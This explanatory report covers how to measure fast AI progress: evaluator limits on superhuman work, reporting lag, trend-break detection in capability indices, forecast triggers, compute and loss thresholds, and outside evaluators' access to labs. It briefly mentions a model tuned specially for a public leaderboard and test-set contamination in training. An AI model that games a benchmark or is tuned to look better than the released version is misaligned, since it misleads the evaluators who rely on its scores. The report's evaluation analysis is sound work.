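Manheim argues that AI may become far better than the best humans in most fields without anyone being able to tell, because evaluators usually judge it by what humans think. Suppose an AI finds a cancer on a scan that looks clear to every doctor. The test counts this as a false alarm and lowers the AI's score. If the patient develops a visible cancer a year later, someone could discover that the AI was right, but only by going back to check. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors believe is dangerous, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked.

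His claim is partly about how much better a system is. Accident records can show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, but not whether the cars would still be safer at much higher speeds, because they have to obey the speed limit.

Parts of this argument have good replies. Manheim makes an exception for competition, and he expected people to notice if AI could prove things that humans couldn't, which they did. Epoch AI, writing about benchmarks in general, recommends open problems and optimisation tasks for the same reason. It also suggests entering AI's work in contests where people already judge each other's work, such as prizes for short stories or research papers. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI's solutions by the same rules as the human contestants' solutions. Contests like these are a good way to test messy work near the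 level of the best humans. Far above that level, Manheim's problem returns, because judges can't rank two arguments if they can't follow either.

The cancer example reflects poor record-keeping more than a limit on what people can know. A hospital could save every alarm, follow the patients for several years and score the AI on their outcomes. The hospital could also test treatments in a randomised trial, at least where doctors thought both options were reasonable. But an ethics committee would be most reluctant to approve a trial of the advice that looked most wrong, which might include some of the most superhuman advice. Doctors would have little reason to try that advice except the AI's record on advice they had been able to check.

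## Designing measurement that keeps up with rapid change

A good test of superhuman ability is still of little use if its results describe last year's systems. If a quantity doubles every *T* days and someone reports it every *D* days, then between reports it grows by a factor of

2^(*D*/*T*).

When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, METR's time horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. These figures are close to doubling times of 196 and 105 days, respectively.

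| Reporting interval | Growth if *T* is 196 days | Growth if *T* is 105 days |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3.6 times | 11 times |
| Half-yearly | 1.9 times | 3.3 times |
| Quarterly | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Monthly | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

If reports come out every *D* days and collecting and publishing the data takes a further *L* days, the newest public figure is *D* + *L* days old just before the next report. The US Census Bureau took ten months to publish its household answers about AI. With yearly reports and a delay like that, the latest figure for a quantity that doubles every 105 days would be about 80 times too low just before the next report. To keep the error below a factor of two, the interval and the delay must total less than one doubling time. For a doubling time of 105 days, a quarterly report published within two weeks would just manage it.

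Quantities that change more slowly can be measured less often. The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in just under 11 months, a doubling time of about 21 months. At that rate, the share would grow by a factor of only 1.5 between yearly reports. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks.

Outsiders also can't see part of the delay. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Even a tester who published results on the day of every release would have had no results for any of the three.

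### Telling a break in trend from noise

Frequent measurement brings more false alarms. Epoch AI's work on its capabilities index shows how to estimate the number. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. To estimate how far a new record could stray from this trend by chance, Epoch AI refits the trend line to 500 resampled versions of the data and adds the usual scatter of models around it. The resulting range should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. For November 12, 2026, the range was 164.5 to 174.1, with the trend at 168.0. Claude Fable 5.2, released three days earlier, scored 174, just inside the upper limit. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI fitted the line to records up to June and has since recalculated scores.

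If an alarm goes off whenever a model lands above the range, one record in 20 will set it off by chance. Epoch AI's data contain 13 records in 21 months, or about seven a year, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%.

Waiting for two high scores in a row cuts this to about 1.5% if the errors are independent, but they aren't fully independent, because successive models take many of the same tests. Waiting also delays the alarm by nearly two months, because records arrive about 53 days apart.

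A real change in pace can also go undetected at first. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the average new record would take about five months to reach the top of the range, six points above the old line. Until then, most new models would still fall within the range.

Epoch AI used a slower and more careful test in April 2026. It fitted eight curves to early data, including a straight line and one that heads to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following months, repeating the process with one more data point each time. It also removed points to see whether a different curve would fit best. On three of its four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the rate of growth. The test came 19 months after the first reasoning models, and even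 the date of the break is uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before those models came out, and found a separate break in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

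Total growth can also appear to speed up because faster-growing companies make up more of the total. Todd calculates that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over that time, OpenAI's revenue grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If a company with $90 million in revenue grew 3.5-fold a year and one with $10 million grew 10-fold, their combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate had changed.

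### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview's score

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. On Anthropic's version of the index, which includes private benchmarks, the earlier record-holders lay close to a line that rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, scored only 1.0 point above it, well within the normal error.

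The apparent acceleration depended on where the analyst put the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, progress afterwards was 1.86 times as fast as before. With the break at Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it was 4.28 times as fast, and some commentators concluded that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in two.

That conclusion rested on a single new model, which isn't enough evidence to tell a one-off jump from a faster pace. After a one-off jump, later records would stay 5.8 points above the old line. If the whole excess came from two months of faster growth and that pace continued, records would be about 23 points above the line six months later.

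Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend, but it couldn't show whether Anthropic's record was still rising quickly, because it belonged to the class of models below Mythos and never held that record. It also came too soon to test whether Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research. Following one class of model over time is a fairer comparison. On Epoch AI's public scale, Opus models improved by about 14 points a year between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and about 18 a year between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, which is enough to explain the difference between the two rates.

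By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, close to the 1.86 from April and far below the 4.28. These estimates share some data, so they don't independently confirm each other. But Anthropic's best public scores also suggest an acceleration. They rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The April warning that Anthropic had sped up was probably correct, but the 4.28 estimate was more than twice too high.

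The cause of the current acceleration is still in dispute. METR guessed that most of it came from AI's help with research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded that OpenAI's pace had also roughly doubled, but in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. On this view, large-scale training in reasoning sped up OpenAI first and Anthropic about a year later. A company can catch up this way only once, whereas automated research could keep speeding up. If coding agents are the main cause, OpenAI should speed up a second time, because its researchers use them too.

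Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the whole exercise because no measure of AI capability has equal units. This is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 4.28, but an alarm can work without equal units if someone published a forecast on the same scale beforehand and the new model clearly beat it. Better error estimates help show whether it did. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a revision of Epoch AI's index that allows direct comparisons between two models, which are more informative than checking whether their error ranges overlap.

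### Indicators and triggers

RAND's 2026 report links each indicator to a question on which forecasters disagree.

| What to watch | Disagreement it bears on |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Whether current methods are enough for general intelligence |
| Share of AI research that AI does | Whether AI progress could speed itself up |
| Productivity and depth of adoption | How far economic change lags behind capability |
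| Cost of training runs and the gains from them | Whether bigger training runs still pay off |
| Cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Whether models can carry out dangerous operations or only describe them |

This makes it more likely that a new measurement will change someone's mind. An economist who expects firms to adopt AI slowly shouldn't change that view because an AI set a new record in mathematics, but might after a sustained rise in productivity.

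Sarma and colleagues expect yearly assessments to be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want analysts to track many imperfect signals in real time, more like traders than traditional technology forecasters. The variety of signals matters as much as how often analysts check them. If two signals each give a false alarm 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will do so at once only 1% of the time. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's April study all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated measures would be.

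RAND recommends tests that companies can't prepare for, such as questions that change every month, tasks that a program generates during the test, and private question sets with strict access controls. GPT-4 could fill in a missing answer option on the MMLU exam 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions in training. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the model it released. Secret questions wouldn't have prevented that, so testers also need to check that they have the model the public will use.

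Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines if, for example, AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers need a more exact definition. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would delay the software trigger by nearly a year for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, at a doubling time of 105 days. "Half of AI research" could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the useful discoveries. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, but the agents that attempted two whole research papers in July did badly.

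A trigger also has to leave time to respond. Suppose a government wants new security measures in place before AI can do projects that take a person four weeks, or 160 hours. Testers report every 91 days, publication takes 30 days and the measures take 90 days to set up, so up to 211 days could pass. At a doubling time of 105 days, the trigger should be

160 / 2^(211/105) ≈ 40 hours.

In their latest results, Kinniment and colleagues at METR already estimate the time horizon of the best public models at about a working week, so this trigger would have been met.

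Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. They argue that AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks without a dramatic change in policy, that people disagree about what each milestone means, and that the right response depends on unforeseeable circumstances. The same history could support firmer commitments, because policymakers may not respond unless they have to. A compromise is to set the procedure in advance but not the decision, for example by requiring a named official to publish a reassessment within 30 days.

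For the gravest risks, some companies also specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. One such ability is helping people with basic technical skills make biological weapons. Evaluators can test for this by asking novices to carry out simulated steps of an attack with and without the model.

### Updating forecasts

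Triggers work best alongside a forecast, because a miss shows which assumption was wrong. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind want researchers to model the sources of AI progress, track the obstacles that might slow it, and watch for when they start to. Their model multiplies yearly growth in hardware performance (1.5-fold), spending on hardware (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (3-fold). Effective computing power therefore grows about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. If spending stopped growing, yearly growth would fall to 4.5-fold, and a thousandfold rise would take 4.6 years instead of just under three. Investment figures could show that change before any benchmark did.

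Panels of forecasters can do the same for questions that no formula covers. Nobody can yet check a forecaster's record on AGI, so Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. If a panel gives 90% ranges for ten questions and four results fall outside them, the organisers have good reason to distrust its longer forecasts, because a well-calibrated panel would do that badly only about 1.3% of the time.

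The record so far suggests forecasting panels react too slowly. In an experiment from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other topics) both underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. An organiser could give more weight to people who have forecast AI well, though it isn't clear that success with one-year forecasts carries over to ten-year ones.

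### Training compute as an early signal

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. It seems well suited as an early signal because companies have to buy chips before training. RAND rates compute trends among the most robust signals available but cautions that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave outsiders a reason to lower that rating. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports him saying that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute involved. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN writes that the figure covers later stages of training as well as the first, and worries that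 international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters could miss dangerous models. A reply there points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation. McCandlish now says that such a threshold would miss some capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. IT之家 reports that since June the company has proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving.

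Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three to six each year, the range Genewein and colleagues cite, the compute needed falls tenfold in 15 to 25 months. A model that required 10²⁶ operations at the start would then require 10²⁵, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or add a test of capability.

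Compute is more useful for estimating what the whole industry could do next, but chip counts can still be misleading. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the industry's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss instead. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross each one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Because loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, it avoids one weakness of a compute threshold. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems, as Anthropic's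 chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Anthropic's reply:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is ahead on the index by about a year's progress. Tracking only loss would therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models, the clearest acceleration in the public data. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scored 12 points below o3 on the index.

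Anthropic also objects that a company can change its loss by altering how it trains its model or formats the test, and that a limit on loss might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. Anthropic wants to combine several measures and share data with OpenAI and others.

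### Who measures what

| Programme | What it measures | How often | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statistical agencies | Business adoption and productivity | Every two weeks and every quarter | Questions change, and agencies revise their figures |
| OECD | Levels of ability in nine domains | First ratings, in beta form | The ratings predate current models |
| UK and US AI institutes | Security-related and general abilities | As they test particular models | They need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models |
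| METR | Time horizons, research speed, companies' risk reports | Periodic updates and separate assessments | Companies can redact evidence |
| Epoch AI | Capability, prices, computing power | Several publications a month | It mostly sees released models |
| AI companies | Internal models, staff use, compute | Whenever they choose | They decide what to publish |

The measurement programmes that update most often provide the least information about ordinary work. Capability scores appear within days or weeks of a new model's release, but they come mainly from tasks with checkable answers. Adoption surveys are also frequent, but they don't measure how well AI does the work. None of these programmes regularly repeats a test on a fixed sample of work from across the economy, so there is no up-to-date curve of task coverage to compare with the capability scores.

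Access is a bigger problem for research inside companies. METR spent eleven weeks assessing one company, Anthropic. In that time, something that doubles every 105 days grows by two-thirds. A permanent arrangement would be faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like these.

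The plan's value will depend on what the evaluators can publish, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to return also has a reason to avoid offending it. So far METR has been willing to criticise, as it did in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. Sarma and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to provide continuous funding for evaluators outside the laboratories, because one-off grants don't keep up with the pace of development.

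According to METR (2025), its programme informs both company risk management and government risk tracking, and includes work on how well automated systems can monitor AI behaviour. Its measurements are therefore more likely to influence decisions, but an error in this one small organisation's methods could also spread to companies and governments at once. Sarma and colleagues note that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the most influential forecasting models.

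### Choosing indicators

Six criteria help decide whether an indicator is worth the trouble.

| Criterion | Question to ask | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does a better reading go with better performance at the thing that matters? | GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss |
| Room to grow | Could it separate systems much better than today's? | METR's enlarged task suite was nearly saturated within weeks |
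| Lead time | Does it move early enough for someone to act? | Hiring falls before annual job figures show it |
| Comparability | Do dates and companies use the same method? | New Census wording nearly doubled reported AI use |
| Resistance to gaming | Would it still be informative if companies tried to improve it? | Meta tuned a model for a leaderboard |
| Cost | Can someone afford to repeat it often enough? | Timing people on 50 tasks of 32 hours costs about $480,000 |

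How much each property of an indicator matters depends on its use. A regulator who bases penalties on an indicator most needs it to be hard to game, while a researcher studying the past doesn't need lead time. Lead time and validity often conflict. Chip orders change early but reveal little about what AI will do for a hospital. Patient survival is the outcome a hospital is trying to improve, but it takes years to measure. Analysts can pair an early indicator with a later one to check how often the early one was right.

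New questions give a test room to grow and make it harder to game, but they also make this year's scores harder to compare with last year's. Testers can reduce the problem by running both the old and new versions on the same models for at least one round. The Census Bureau could have done something similar when it reworded its survey question in November 2025, by giving half the businesses the old question and half the new one. The difference between the two groups would have shown how much of the jump from 10% to 18% came from the wording, so analysts could have joined the old and new series without guessing.
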